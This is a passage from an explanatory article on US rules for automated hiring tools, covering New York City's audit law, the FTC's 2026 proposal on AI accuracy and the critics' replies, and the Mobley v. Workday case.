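New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, requires employers that rely heavily on an automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor examine it every year and to publish the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, the same ratio of selection rates that the four-fifths rule uses. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the overall median.

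The calibrated score from the running example gives 0.7 to 60 of A's applicants and 20 of B's, and 0.2 to everyone else. The median of all 200 scores is 0.2, so 60 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B score above it, and B's impact ratio is 0.33. The perfect screener's ratio is 0.60. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so neither result is illegal under it. But the published figure measures only the outcome gap, which can start a disparate impact case. The law doesn't require the employer to publish evidence about whether the tool picks good workers, which might answer such a case.

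### The dispute over truthful output

The FTC has also proposed to make accuracy a legal standard for AI systems. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to what the order called the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC published the resulting proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 1 July after a 2–0 vote.

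The argument has four steps, which Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* sets out:

1. AI companies market their systems as tools that give the best answer they reasonably can.
2. Consumers therefore expect accuracy, and one developer found that they accept answers without further checking more than 90 per cent of the time.
3. A company that deliberately steers its system towards another goal, without clearly telling users, is probably deceiving them.
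4. A state law that pressures a company into such steering may conflict with the federal ban on deception, and federal law would then override it.

The FTC names Colorado as a source of this pressure, because a company might alter outputs to avoid a disparate impact. Honest mistakes, including a chatbot's invented facts, do not count as deception. A company can also protect itself by prominently disclosing that its system puts another goal ahead of accuracy.

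The proposal makes sense in one version of the running example. Suppose a vendor sells the perfect screener as a way to find people who can do the job, then changes it to select 40 from each group without telling the employer. The employer would not know why its new hires had got worse and would have good reason to feel deceived.

The result is different if the records list only 30 of B's 40 qualified applicants. A vendor that corrects its screener will then select 50 from A and 40 from B. Its accuracy rises from 95 to 100 per cent measured against the truth, but falls from 100 to 95 per cent measured against the records, because its selections now differ from them for ten of the 200 applicants. An official who took the records as the truth would accuse the vendor of suppressing accuracy when the correction had improved it.

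Civil-rights and consumer groups base much of their reply on such errors. The ACLU (2026) argues that the FTC offers a false choice between obeying discrimination law and telling the truth, because unregulated systems often make flawed predictions. One of its examples is a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted male candidates because men searched for jobs more aggressively, a behaviour unrelated to their qualifications. In the National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, Odette Williamson goes further and says that removing bias makes systems "more accurate, not less".

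That is true when bias means error, as with the health program that used cost as a stand-in for need. It is not always true when bias means unequal outcomes, because equalising the perfect screener's selections causes 20 mistakes. The FTC's position overgeneralises in the other direction. Some efforts to reduce disparate impact would make a system less accurate, but whether a particular change does depends on evidence about the labels.

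The ACLU also separates speech from conduct. A chatbot's answer about politics may be protected speech, but choosing whom to hire is conduct, and governments have long regulated discrimination in hiring. This distinction answers the charge that discrimination laws censor the truth, though a law about conduct could still lead a vendor to sell a less accurate product. The ACLU's point about expectations is stronger. The FTC offers no evidence that consumers expect AI systems to ignore discrimination law. An employer buying a screening tool presumably wants one it can use legally, and applicants would expect the same.

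*Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, challenges the idea of accuracy itself. It argues that a language model has no neutral state for developers to steer it away from, because its accuracy is a product of training and design. Many requests also have no best answer to compare with. When the firm asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century, it got three different lists, all defensible. The objection is good for open questions like that one, but weaker for a hiring screener, since the employer can check whether the people the screener selects succeed.

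ZwillGen's other example is face recognition, which worked badly for women and people with darker skin until developers improved the training data. By "bias" the firm means uneven accuracy, and correcting that makes a system better, whereas the FTC is worried about altering accurate results so that groups come out equal. Li and colleagues found the same confusion between the two senses of "bias" in research papers.

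Some critics of the FTC's policy statement share its dislike of Colorado's law. Purnell and Thierer (2026), writing for a free-market think tank in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”*, agree that a patchwork of state rules is harmful. But they argue that the FTC is repeating Colorado's mistake, because officials would have to decide whether a system's answers match its company's stated values. The advocacy group TechFreedom compares this to policing the balance of encyclopedias or cable news. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, object to the government making itself the judge of truth.

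These objections apply most clearly to chatbots that discuss history or politics. Since *Griggs*, courts have judged claims about a hiring test's accuracy using evidence of how people perform at work, and they could judge a vendor's claims about its software the same way. ZwillGen suggests something similar, since the FTC can already require companies to substantiate their advertising claims.

### What binds employers now

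Title VII and the 1991 Act still bind employers, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute and the Office of Legal Counsel cannot overrule the Supreme Court. The Office's opinion guides federal agencies, but judges do not have to accept its reasoning. The Supreme Court expressly left open in *Ricci* whether disparate impact is compatible with the Constitution. The main change so far is in who is likely to sue. Federal agencies have largely withdrawn, but a rejected applicant can still file a charge with the EEOC and then go to court alone.

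The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it means for an employer |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII and the 1991 Act | In force | It must not treat people differently by group, and must justify a practice that causes a disparate impact |
| Uniform Guidelines | In effect as of June 2026, with an EEOC proposal to rescind them | It should validate a test that has adverse impact, though the Justice Department considers this requirement unlawful |
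| FTC proposal on accuracy | Still listed as a proposal at the end of August, with no sign of a final version since | It has no new duty, and even a final policy statement would not have the force of law |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force | It must commission yearly audits of automated hiring tools and publish the impact ratios |
| Connecticut's AI law | Began to take effect on 1 October 2026 | It cannot use automation as a defence to a discrimination claim, but a court may take its bias testing into account |
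| Colorado's replacement law | Starts on 1 January 2027, but a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after a ruling in the xAI case | It must prepare notices, explanations and human review |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Start on 1 January 2027 | If the rules cover it, it must let people opt out of automated decisions |

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man is suing the software company Workday after employers using its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. A federal court in California ruled in 2024 that the disparate impact claims could proceed against Workday itself, although it was not the employer. In 2025 the court let the case go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Their claims rest on a separate age discrimination statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left out of its opinion. If the case reaches trial, the applicants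 will need to show that the software caused a gap, and the dispute will then be over whether Workday can justify how the software screens people.
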